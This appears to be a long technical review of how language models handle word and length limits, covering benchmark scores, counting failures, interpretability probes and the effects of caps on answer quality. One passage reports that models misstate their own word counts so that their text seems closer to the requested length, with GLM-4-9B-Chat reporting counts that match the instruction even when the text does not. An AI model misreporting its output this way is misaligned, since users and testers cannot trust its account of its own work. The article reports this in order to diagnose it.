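For a 200-word cap, the cap checker passes a 180-word answer and fails a 220-word one, but the exact score rates the 220-word answer well above the other. Someone who used the exact score to choose a model for this cap could end up with the one that breaks it more often. The score and its penalties have to match the kind of limit. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues penalize short answers more because a user can delete extra text but would have to write what is missing. They chose the penalty weights themselves, 5 for short answers and 2 for long ones, and a publisher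 with a fixed space on the page might want them reversed.

Even the matching score does not measure how often a model complies. A model that wrote 202 words every time would average 98 on the cap score while exceeding the cap every time. A high cap score means that overruns were either rare or small, and only a pass rate can distinguish between the two.

### Scores by kind of limit and length

On exact targets, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60, about the score a model would get by always writing 10% too little or 25% too much. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with 75.4, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning at 61.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.0. Caps looked far easier, with 19 models scoring above 90, compared with only six on floors.

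The averages conceal very different results at different lengths, as two of the models show.

| Model and kind of limit | 16 words | 128 words | 1,024 words | 8,192 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, exact | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 16.7 |
| o3-mini, cap | 99.2 | 100 | 97.9 | 100 |
| o3-mini, floor | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o, exact | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o, cap | 98.4 | 89.2 | 100 | 100 |
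| GPT-4o, floor | 99.7 | 100 | 90.4 | 1.9 |

GPT-4o's results at 8,192 words show why caps look easy. It missed the exact target by 86% on average, and an answer that falls short by that much has only about 1,150 words. Such an answer fails an exact target or a floor almost completely but satisfies a cap, so GPT-4o scored 100 on the cap without needing to control its length. A cap only tests a model when it is shorter than the answer the model would otherwise write. In *LIFEBench*, that mostly happens with short caps. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 52.8 with a 16-word cap and 97.5 with an 8,192-word cap.

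Most people who write limits want between 50 and 500 words. The headline averages understate how well the models did in that range, because they give targets of 4,096 and 8,192 words as much weight as targets of 128 and 256. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored between 70 and 80 on exact targets from 64 to 512 words. GPT-4o still made large errors for such short texts, missing by about a fifth at 128 and 256 words.

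Nearly every model did worst on the longest targets. At 8,192 words the best exact score was 39.4, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on average models stopped early, declined the task or otherwise avoided the required length in more than a tenth of their answers. The models' maximum output lengths explain little of this. The researchers asked for at least 32,768 words, or about as many as a model's maximum allowed if that was smaller. Only seven models met the request even in the longest tenth of their outputs, and most of the others stopped far below their maximum. The researchers suspect that models fall short partly because they keep poor track of how much they have written.

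Scores also varied by task and language. Nineteen of the models scored lowest on summaries, and nearly all of them did worse in Chinese than in English, where they were less likely to write too much. A limit that works for short questions may therefore need a separate test on long documents. Reasoning before answering raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's exact score from 55.4 to 61.3, hardly changed Qwen3-32B's, and lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 48.4 to 44.0.

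The results also include a real example of the outlier problem. Suri-I-ORPO, a small model trained to write long texts, exceeded a 16-word cap by an average of 1,838%, yet it scored 53.6. The score shows that many of its answers were within the cap or close to it. Others ran to hundreds or thousands of words, which raised the average so much that the model appears to have ignored the cap entirely.

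### Newer models

Most of those 26 models are now old, but *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on the same tasks. It adapted *LIFEBench* to limits of 32 to 1,024 tokens and kept the scoring formulas.

| Model | Exact | Cap | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 77.9 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.4 | 65.4 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 47.8 | 72.7 | 98.9 |
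| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.5 | 51.5 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 53.2 | 67.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 70.7 | 100 |

The newer models do better than GPT-4o on exact targets only when they reason first, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which gains two points without reasoning. They all do worse than GPT-4o on caps, and their nearly perfect floor scores suggest that this is because they write too much. GPT-5.4 without reasoning missed exact targets by 135% on average. An answer can't be more than 100% too short, so some of its answers were more than twice the requested length, though a few extreme ones could account for most of the average.

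The researchers caution against comparing these scores with the original results because the unit changed, and the range of lengths is also narrower. The scores therefore don't show that models have become worse at following word limits. Reddy and colleagues found that tokens are a harder unit than words. The most recent evidence for words is still WISE, in which even the best model missed about a fifth of its exact targets. Its figures are pass rates on answers of 5 to 12 words, so they can't be compared with length scores either. Someone who needs to know how a current model handles a 150-word cap will learn more by running a hundred of their own prompts and checking the word counts with a two-line script.

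## Finding out whether the model can count

A word count alone doesn't explain why a response ran over its limit, so fixing the problem requires finding out whether the model can count. This takes two separate tests.

One test checks whether the model can count items already in the prompt, such as the refunds in a customer's history, and the other checks whether it can track the length of a text it is still writing. The model can go through a finished list before it answers and only has to report one number, but while it writes, the count changes with every word and it has to act on the count at the right moment. A model that does well on the first test may therefore still lose track of its own text.

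### Counting items in the prompt

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each prompt contained a list in brackets, and the model had to give the number of items as a single integer. The lists had 3 to 15 items and came in five kinds: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, and random strings of letters and digits. Every model received the same 1,300 prompts, 20 for each combination of length and kind.

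The table shows how often five of the models were right on common words. Each figure covers 20 lists, so 5% is a single list.

| Model | 5 items | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 90% | 85% | 100% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 85% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 95% | 80% | 95% | 60% | 85% | 60% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90% | 15% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
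| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 75% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen 2.5 32B counted every 10-item list correctly and almost every 11-item list incorrectly. Length alone can't explain this, because its accuracy recovered at 12 items and again at 14. The model tended to answer with even numbers, and nearly always answered 12 for lists of 11. Across all five kinds of list, its accuracy was 40 points higher on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items than on lists of 11, 13 and 15. Gemma 2 27B showed a weaker version of the same pattern. When Llama and OLMo miscounted, they almost always answered too low.

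When a model applies a limit, it matters whether it counts too high or too low. Suppose an assistant has to reject orders of more than 12 items. Llama's most common wrong answers were 10, 11 and 12, so it could easily let a 14-item order through. If the maximum were 11, Qwen 2.5 32B would tend to reject orders of exactly 11 items.

A model that tends to give one number will be right by accident whenever that number is correct. OLMo's most common wrong answer was 11. On random strings, it gave the right count for about 85% of the 11-item lists and none of the 13-item lists. Someone who tested only 11-item lists would have concluded that it could count, so a test should include the lengths on either side of the one that matters.

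These errors also occur outside bracket puzzles. When Ait Hou and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 32B how many arguments it would pass to a software tool, it did 90 points better on even lists than on odd ones, about the same gap as with brackets. When they put the items into a paragraph about warehouse stock, it got only 13% of the even lists right.

#### Tokens are not the main problem here

All seven models scored 7 to 24 points higher at counting random strings than common words, even though the strings were split into more tokens. In one pair of examples, 11 common words took 11 tokens and 11 random strings took 49. On lists of 15, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 0% with common words and 90% with random strings. These results don't fit a common explanation for poor counting, which is that a model receiving each item in several tokens might count the tokens or lose track of which ones belong together.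 If that were the cause, the most heavily split items should be the hardest to count.

This rules out the simple claim that more tokens per item make a list harder to count. Extra tokens could still make counting somewhat harder, because random strings also differ from one another more than everyday nouns do. That may make them easier to keep apart, which could outweigh the effect of the extra tokens.

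The researchers also tested whether Qwen 2.5 32B counts space-separated pieces instead of items. They included one two-word item, such as "new york", in each list. For lists with an even number of items, roughly 65 to 78% of the model's answers gave the number of items and at most 12.5% gave the number of pieces. The odd lists are less informative than the paper suggests, because a list of 11 items has 12 pieces, and 12 is also the even number that the model tends to give for 11 items.

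### Reading a count from inside the model

A wrong answer could mean that the model never formed a correct count, or that it formed one and failed to report it. Linear probes can help distinguish these cases. At every position in a text, a model has a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. The activations after the last layer determine the next token. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a model's activations. Ait Hou and colleagues built theirs in four steps.

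1. They gave each model 520 lists of common words, 40 of each length, and recorded its activations at the position where it was about to answer.
2. They took four-fifths of the lists and found the weighted sum of the activations that best matched the true number of items.
3. They applied the same weights to the remaining fifth, rounded the result and compared it with the true number. They repeated this until every list had served as a test.
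4. They ran the procedure again with the true numbers shuffled among the lists. The probe was then right about 7% of the time, which is roughly chance with 13 possible lengths.

With the true numbers in place, the last-layer probes were right on 92 to 98% of the lists. On lists that the model had got wrong, they recovered the true count 85 to 96% of the time. On 11-item lists, the probe for Qwen 2.5 32B was right 85% of the time, while the model was right 5% of the time.

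The researchers also found that the correct digit led in the middle layers, but the wrong one overtook it near the last layer. After Qwen 2.5 32B wrote the first "1" of its answer for an 11-item list, it gave "2" a probability of about 89% and another "1" a probability of 11%.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Common words are often single tokens, so a longer list also means a longer prompt, and a probe could score well by reading the position of the answer instead of a count. When the researchers trained a probe on lists of up to 10 items, it estimated about 10 for every longer list. It had evidently found a pattern that holds within a limited range rather than a general counter.

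### One cause or several

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) proposes a single cause for counting failures in several model families. To choose a token, a model compares its final activations with a row of stored numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the token whose row matches best gets the highest score. As a count goes up, the activations shift in a particular direction. If that direction is at right angles to the rows for the digits, the shift leaves the digits' scores unchanged, so the model's internal count has no effect on which digit it writes.

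Garcia measured the cosine of the angle between the count direction and the digit rows, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine never exceeded 0.032 in Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral models with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters, yet probes read the count almost perfectly.

In the main experiment, Garcia asked Qwen3-8B questions such as "How many cats are in the passage?", where the passage also mentioned other animals. Garcia then tried to repair the model, first by retraining only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9, which hold 36,864 parameters. In a second attempt, Garcia adjusted the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier positions, by training 7.67 million added parameters.

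| Qwen3-8B | Correct when it could only choose a digit | Correct when it could write anything |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 0% |
| Attention adjusted | 96.0% | 83.1% |

The 83.1% comes from training on a mix of counting and addition tasks. Training on counting alone gave between 94.5% and 97.0%. The repair to the digit rows worked only when the software restricted the model to writing digits. Without that restriction, spaces, line breaks and punctuation outscored the digits. Garcia treats this repair as a way to locate the fault and recommends the attention repair for actual use.

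The small cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Garcia answers that useful information can line up with the output, since the direction for the token a model is about to write has a cosine of about 0.115. But two of the paper's own results are hard to reconcile with its explanation. On more natural prompts, such as recipes and news items, Qwen3-8B was right 88.7% of the time with a cosine of only 0.015, so poor alignment evidently doesn't prevent good counting. In a comparison that trained each repair once, adjusting the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, raised accuracy to 96.0%, against 63.5% for the attention repair. The feed-forward repair still left the correct digit poorly aligned with the output by Garcia's own measure.

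Ait Hou and colleagues tested directly whether the same mistake has the same cause in different models. They reversed and halved the output of one late feed-forward block, a change that had looked promising in Qwen 2.5 32B. It corrected about 20% of that model's failures on long odd lists and 25% of Qwen 2.5 14B's, but only 5.5% of Gemma 2 27B's. The change also did damage elsewhere, fixing 84 answers in Qwen but breaking 182.

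Other studies found that wrong answers take over late in the network. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small models a list containing the word "apple" ten times and asked how often it appeared. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, and the 3B and 7B Qwen models were right. Probes could read the count in all five. In the three that failed, a feed-forward block about 85 to 93% of the way through the network replaced a different number with the wrong one.

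Small changes in the list could remove the error. Llama 3.2 3B counted correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words. Llama 3.2 1B still answered 8 with commas, but it correctly counted ten repetitions of "1" or "0". With the block disabled, the 1B model still answered 8 for ten apples, and its answer for twelve apples changed from 8 to 16. All five models, including the two that could count ten apples, failed when a banana replaced one of the ten apples. Venkatesh ran each condition ten times, but with randomness off the runs were identical, so each result is based on one prompt.

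*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that probes could find the character count, but that a few late components, mostly in the last two layers, made the correct answer less likely. Such suppression could affect how well models follow character limits as well as how well they solve word puzzles.

These studies all find that the count is often readable inside a model that gives the wrong answer, but they differ on how it gets lost. Garcia argues that the count points in a direction that barely affects the digits the model writes, and that this holds across model families. Venkatesh and the character study describe late components that replace or suppress the right answer, and Ait Hou and colleagues find that the failure differs from model to model. The evidence for several causes is stronger than the evidence for one. Poor alignment between the count and the digits doesn't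 explain why a model is right at 10 items, wrong at 11 and mostly right again at 12, though it might explain why a model is generally bad at writing counts. The experiments aren't fully comparable, however, because Garcia's repairs covered single digits and the most striking failures in the list study involve two-digit counts.

A change of format or training that fixes counting in one model may not help another. However the dispute is settled, people who write limits have to repeat the test for each model.

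### Why attention makes counting hard

Attention usually combines information by taking a weighted average over earlier positions. An average preserves proportions but loses totals, so five spaces among ten characters give the same result as fifty among a hundred. To recover the total, the model needs a fixed reference, such as a marker that appears exactly once.

Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, analysed the simplest version of this, a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a text with one end marker. If the text contains *n* spaces and no letters, the spaces receive this share of the attention:

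share = n / (n + γ)

γ is the weight of the marker relative to one space. With γ = 10, going from one space to two raises the share by 0.076, but going from 100 to 101 raises it by only 0.0008, so neighbouring numbers become harder to tell apart as the count grows. A much larger γ makes the steps nearly equal but also tiny, so the next stage has to magnify them greatly.

Shaffy and colleagues prove that such a layer can still count correctly up to any chosen maximum *L*, provided that it rounds the result and its parameters are large enough. Without layer normalization, a step models usually include to rescale their activations, the required parameter size grows in proportion to *L*. With an adjustable rescaling after attention, it grows only as *L* to the power ¾, but with a fixed rescaling before attention, no parameters let the layer count correctly beyond a certain length.

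The size of the parameters can stay bounded if the model treats each possible count as a separate category, which is closer to how a language model chooses a digit. But the model then has to store a separate row for each count. The proofs establish which parameters could let a model count, but not whether training would find them, and real models have many layers. The proofs still explain why counting large numbers in one step is demanding, even for a system that handles far more complicated text.

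More layers help, but each adds only a limited amount of computation before the model has to answer. Shaffy and colleagues cite research by Hasani and others, which found that models build up counts across layers and become less precise as the numbers grow. Splitting the input into smaller parts and counting each separately restored accuracy. A prompt writer can ask the model to do the same, for example by counting the items in each paragraph and then adding the results.

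### Counting by writing the items out

The most effective remedy in the list study was having the model write out the items before giving the total. Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B then reached about 98 to 100% accuracy on both even and odd lists. OLMo, which had failed nearly all the longer lists of common words, reached 100% on even lists and 97% on odd ones.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, examined why this works. They scattered up to 20 short records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked 12 sets of open models to count them, with and without reasoning before the answer. Without reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest passages was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Reasoning raised every set's average accuracy, by 28 to 63 percentage points.

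In the two models studied most closely, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the count was imprecise when the models answered immediately, because they drew on all the records together. When they reasoned first, they went to one record at a time and wrote it down. They then used the text they had written to keep track of their progress, even if they didn't number the records.

The researchers tested this by copying the activations from a later item in the model's written list to an earlier one. The model then continued from the later item in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma. Without the copying, this happened in none of Qwen's trials and two of Gemma's. Before the model gave its total, they also erased the activations for parts of the text. By then, erasing the original records made no difference, but erasing the model's own list cut Qwen's accuracy from 97% to 1%, so the total evidently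 came from that list.

Writing items out turns one hard count into a series of easy steps, but each step can still fail. If a model has an independent 1% chance of missing each of 20 records, it will find them all about 82% of the time. With a 5% chance of a miss, that falls to 36%. Long passages make misses more likely. With five records in 1,000 tokens, reasoning raised Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy from 36.7% to 100%, but with five records in 20,000 tokens, it raised accuracy only from 33.3% to 43.3%.

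Turning on reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will count carefully. Ait Hou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason, with its reasoning on. It got only 45% of the common-word lists right and showed the same preference for even numbers as Qwen 2.5 32B. "List each item on a numbered line, then give the total" is therefore a safer instruction than "think carefully", and the written list makes any omission visible.

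### Tracking length while writing

A model can't list its words before it has written them, so a direct answer requires a running estimate of its length. The most detailed study of this is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width, as in old emails and source code. The model isn't told the width and has to infer it from the preceding lines.

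In the paper's main example, each line has room for 50 characters, and the current one has reached 42 with the words "also called". The word "tin" would fit next, but "aluminum" with a full stop needs ten more characters, including the space, so the model should start a new line. The researchers also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

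#### Characters written

The model first estimates how many characters the current line contains. Several attention heads, components that gather information from earlier positions, attend to the last line break. Together they estimate the number of tokens since that break, multiply it by about four characters per token, and adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

Probes in an early layer recovered the character count only approximately, typically missing by about five characters. The model represents the count with a set of overlapping signals rather than a single rising number. Each signal is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the line gets longer, so the model distinguishes 20 from 25 characters more sharply than 120 from 125.

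#### Characters remaining

At each line break, the model stores the width of the line just finished. Other attention heads compare this width with the current count. They transform the two quantities so that a count matches a width slightly greater than itself, which makes the heads respond strongly when the line is nearly full.

One such head isn't enough to estimate the remaining space well, because it can respond in much the same way with 5 characters left as with 17. The model gets a clearer estimate by adding the outputs of several heads that respond at different distances from the edge.

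#### The decision to break

Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents these two lengths in nearly separate directions, so a simple line can divide words that fit from words that don't. Using only this line, the researchers ranked a place that needed a break above one that didn't about 91% of the time.

The researchers also altered the stored quantities to check that the model relied on them. Replacing the activations for a count of 42 with those typical of another count changed whether the model predicted a line break. So did altering its estimate of the remaining characters.

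Inserted characters can also disrupt the count. Adding "@@", a marker used in files that list changes to code, drew some attention heads away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction, even though the line was not made longer. The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly resembled code or separators.

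#### From lines to word limits

This is strong evidence that a model can track length without writing down the count, but line breaks are an easy case. The training data contain many examples of wrapped text, every earlier line shows the required width, and the count restarts after at most 150 characters, or roughly 25 English words. An error of a few characters also matters only when the next word barely fits. A 300-word limit is given as a number in an instruction and applies to a much longer text, with no point at which the count restarts. The countdown mechanism that Dunefsky and colleagues found is closer to that task, but it also produces estimates.

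A rough count could be enough to stay under a cap but not to hit an exact target. A model that can't distinguish 90 words from 100 can stay under a 100-word cap by finishing early, but it can't reliably stop at exactly 100.

### Asking the model how much it has written

Most people who set limits can't inspect activations, but they can ask a model how many words it wrote. *LIFEBench* had each model add a word count to the end of its text, then compared the requested length, the actual length and the length the model reported.

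In the examples, models exceeded short limits but underreported their length, and fell short of long limits but overreported it. Both reporting errors made the text seem closer to the requested length than it was. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported counts that matched the instruction even when its text didn't, as if it had complied. A model's report of its own word count therefore can't replace a checker that counts the words.

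The comparison can still help to diagnose a failure. Suppose the cap is 100 words.

| Actual words | Reported words | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| 109 | 109 | the model can count the finished text but didn't stop in time |
| 118 | 97 | the model lost count |
| 118 | 100 | the model lost count or repeated the number in the instruction |

The tester can separate the two explanations in the last row by pasting the text into a new conversation and asking for its length without mentioning the limit. If the answer is now 118, the model can count the text and was probably repeating the limit before. If the answer is 100 again, the model probably miscounts. Repeating the test with texts of several lengths makes a coincidence less likely.

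Like *LIFEBench*, the test doesn't show whether a model keeps an accurate count while it writes. The model reports its count after it has finished, when it may be able to go back over the text word by word. It could therefore report the correct count without having had the right one at word 85, when it needed to start wrapping up.

### Current models, reasoning and tools

Most studies of how models count internally use small or older open models, because outside researchers can't record the activations of closed ones. Gurnee and colleagues studied a closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it is old by now. A current frontier model shouldn't be expected to make the same specific errors, such as Qwen 2.5 32B's trouble with 11 items. It is more likely that counting in a single step still gets harder as numbers grow and that writing down intermediate results still helps.

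Behavioural tests show large gains. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) scores each model's counting capacity, both when it answers immediately and when it reasons first.

| Model | Immediate answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 210 | 223 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 364 | 364 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
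| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 518 |

The newer models score many times higher than GPT-4 Turbo, but reasoning makes little consistent difference, whereas Shan and colleagues found large gains from it in open models. The tasks differ, and a model that already counts well without reasoning has less to gain. The scores rank models on one task and can't be converted into a compliance rate for a word limit.

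A model may reason even before an "immediate" answer. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested models on counting dots in images and asked for only the number. Gemini 3.7 Flash still used a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, and 3,146 when there were 150 dots. It counted exactly up to about 150 dots and usually answered too low beyond that. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell by 9.4 points when reasoning was switched off. These results concern images, but a prompt that says "answer with the number only" doesn't turn reasoning off for text either, so anyone testing counting without reasoning should check how many reasoning tokens the provider reports.

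A model that can run code can count a list or a draft with a short program, so it doesn't need to count accurately on its own. There is little published evidence on how reliably current models do this without being told to, so a test should check the record of tool calls as well as the final number. It should also confirm that the model counted the text it sent, because a 98-word draft can still go over a 100-word limit if the model adds a greeting after counting.

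## Checking whether a cap changes the length and quality of the answer

A tester has to know what the model would have written without the cap, because a word count doesn't show whether the model padded its answer towards the cap or left out something the reader needed.

### Three versions of the same prompt

The test uses a set of prompts, each in three otherwise identical versions with no cap, a tight cap and a loose cap. The uncapped version comes first because it shows the model's usual length. If that is 400 words, 200 would be a tight cap and 1,000 a loose one.

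Under the loose cap, a model that treats the number only as a maximum will still write about 400 words, since its answers already fit, while a model that treats it as a target will write more. The tight cap should shorten the answers in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two readings, but it shows what the model leaves out.

Testing a cap close to the model's usual answer length is less informative. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* lists word counts near a model's natural length among the prompt edits that often fail to produce a specific length. The test prompts should also include questions that need only a one-sentence answer, such as when a shop closes, because padding is easiest to see in those answers.

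### Eight models with and without a cap

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (November 2026) contains the data for such a test. The researchers asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?", and added "Write no more than 50 words" or the same sentence with a larger number. The uncapped prompt was the same without that sentence. Each model answered every question five times per condition, apart from a few refusals. The table shows mean lengths in words.

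| Model | No cap | Cap of 50 | Cap of 200 | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 1,000 relative to no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 422 | 49 | 190 | 881 | 2.1 times |
| Kimi K3 | 441 | 48 | 190 | 732 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-4o | 268 | 45 | 185 | 504 | 1.9 times |
| GLM-5.2 | 382 | 44 | 168 | 587 | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 373 | 43 | 163 | 571 | 1.5 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 393 | 42 | 146 | 612 | 1.6 times |
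| Gemma 4 31B | 317 | 41 | 143 | 442 | 1.4 times |
| Grok 4 | 181 | 36 | 107 | 280 | 1.5 times |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 49 words with a 50-word cap and 190 with a 200-word cap, close to the limit both times. A 1,000-word cap only forbids longer answers, but adding one more than doubled the average length, from 422 words without a cap to 881.

All eight models wrote more with a 1,000-word cap than with no cap, but the size of the increase varied widely. Claude wrote 459 more words, closing 79% of the gap between its uncapped length and the cap, while Grok 4 wrote 99 more, closing only 12%.

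Grok 4 also shortened its answers more than it had to. It averaged 181 words without a cap and 107 with a cap of 200. Some of its uncapped answers probably exceeded 200 words, but shortening only those probably wouldn't lower the mean that much. Its answers seem to get longer or shorter with the cap while staying well below it, so the cap seems to act as neither a strict ceiling nor a strict target.

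When Reddy and colleagues asked models to summarise research papers at a fixed length, GPT-4o's typical length followed the requested number more closely than any other model's. Under the 1,000-word cap in the argument study, GPT-4o averaged about 500 words. This suggests that GPT-4o responds differently to a cap than to a target, though the comparison is loose because a research paper offers more material than a question about school uniforms.

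All 28 questions suit an essay, and the prompt used the word "essay" in its instruction not to add a title. These data therefore don't show whether a 100-word cap makes a model pad an answer that needs only ten words.

### Why a loose cap might lengthen an answer

The study didn't test the cause, so any explanation is conjecture. The number may hint at the kind of text the user expects. People rarely set a 1,000-word cap when they want two paragraphs. In the text that models learn from, such caps probably appear mostly in essay assignments and calls for submissions, where writers tend to use most of their allowance. This would also explain why Grok 4 wrote less under a 200-word cap, even though its average answer without a cap was already within that limit.

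Training may also contribute. If developers reward a model for landing near a requested length and don't distinguish caps from exact targets, the model learns to write close to any length it is given. Alternatively, models may keep everyday answers short by default so that they are readable, and a large cap may signal that a longer answer is acceptable.

A tester can check the first explanation by giving a technical reason for the cap, as in "no more than 1,000 words, because the form cuts off anything longer". If the answers then return to their uncapped length, the model was probably treating the number as a hint.

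### What a shorter answer leaves out

In the argument study, the researchers also had a list of the main arguments on both sides of each question, typically nine, and a judge model recorded which ones each answer asserted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asserted 31% of them (about three of nine) in answers of up to 100 words, 49% (about four) in answers of 300 to 500 words, and 57% (about five) in answers of 700 to 1,000 words.

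The length of each argument changed more. Claude used about six words per argument at the 50-word cap (about 12% of its answer), about 21 without a cap, and about 35 at the 1,000-word cap. These figures are estimated from averages, but they suggest that the 1,000-word cap mainly led Claude to write longer explanations of points it would have made anyway.

Chance partly determines which arguments a model keeps under a tight cap. Only 13 to 22% of the listed arguments, depending on the model, appeared in at least three of the five runs at every cap from 50 to 200 words. The arguments that models kept most consistently leaned libertarian on social questions and left on economic ones. The longer answers leaned the same way, so the caps didn't create the lean, but a reader of a 50-word answer sees fewer opposing points.

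### The cost of a 3,000-word cap

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a cap lowers performance on a much larger task. A model reads ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis and writes a brief with the analysis that a planning staff needs before anyone proposes a course of action. Experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements for the ten scenarios, and a judge model checks each brief against them. The score weights the requirements by importance and subtracts points for specified mistakes, with 1 as a perfect score.

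The standard prompt sets a 3,000-word cap and warns that the graders will never see anything beyond it. The researchers also ran all 20 models without the cap. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 0.485 to 0.562, and its briefs grew from 2,333 to 7,084 words. Eighteen models scored higher without the cap, and the average gain over all 20 was 0.098.

The GPT-6 Astra results give the cleanest estimate of how much compression reduces quality, because none of the model's capped briefs exceeded 2,504 words and therefore none lost its ending. That estimate may still overstate the effect of a 3,000-word limit, since the briefs averaged 667 words under that limit.

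For other models, the gain came both from having more room and from no longer having briefs cut. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 0.514 to 0.699 without the cap, but 27 of its 30 capped briefs had run over and lost their endings. Thirteen of the 20 models had at least some briefs cut, despite the warning in the prompt. Anyone testing a software-enforced cap should therefore score the complete outputs as well as the shortened ones, to see how much of the loss comes from the cutting.

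Gemini 3.1 Pro's briefs averaged 2,090 words with the 3,000-word cap and fewer than 1,800 without it, and its score fell slightly when the cap was removed. The cap seems to have lengthened Gemini's briefs, but it held GPT-6 Astra's to a third of their uncapped length, so whether a cap is tight or loose depends on the model as much as on the number.

The models ranked almost the same with and without the cap (a rank correlation of 0.95), although Claude Opus 5 went from third to first. A capped test can therefore be good enough for comparing models even when it understates what each can do. Scores also correlated much more strongly with length without the cap (a rank correlation of 0.70, against 0.26 with it), because a longer brief has more chances to meet a requirement.

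GPT-6 Astra's extra 4,751 words raised its score by about 16%. The scoring doesn't account for the reader's time, so the higher score doesn't prove that the longer brief is better. The extra words might be useful in an archive, but a commander with twenty minutes probably wouldn't want them.

### When a tight cap makes an answer wrong

A cap can reduce detail gradually, but on problems that require working it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) tested 31 prompts on mathematics problems, including "Be concise" and word caps from 1 to 100. On one set of problems, GPT-4o was right 81% of the time when it worked step by step (586 tokens), 80% when told to be concise (415 tokens), and 42% when it gave only the final answer.

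Lee and colleagues explain this by proposing that each question *i* needs a minimum number of tokens, τ*ᵢ*, and that a model answers correctly exactly when its response length *t* is at least τ*ᵢ*. On one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded with nearly every prompt that produced more than about 53 tokens and failed with nearly every prompt that produced fewer. Over all the questions, the rule matched 90 to 97% of outcomes. That figure somewhat overstates the rule's accuracy, because the researchers chose each threshold to fit the same answers, and any question that a model always gets right fits perfectly.

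If the thresholds are roughly real, a cap does no harm until it drops below the length some question needs, and then the answer to that question fails outright. An average score can hide this, because a 60-word cap might not affect nine easy questions but cause the model to fail a tenth, harder one, so it helps to score the hard prompts separately. The risk is probably smaller for models that reason separately before they answer, since they can work through the problem outside the cap.

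A cap may also make answers more accurate. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, limited answers to under 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. Large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points, while small models' accuracy fell by 3.1. Hakim concludes that large models make errors because their answers are too long.

The selection of problems weakens that conclusion. Hakim tested the caps on only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones. Some of those failures were probably chance results of one prompt wording, so almost any new prompt would have raised the large models' scores. Running the caps on the other 1,370 problems would show whether they do more good than harm. The gap between small and large models also didn't shrink on the reading-comprehension problems.

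### Comparing short and long answers fairly

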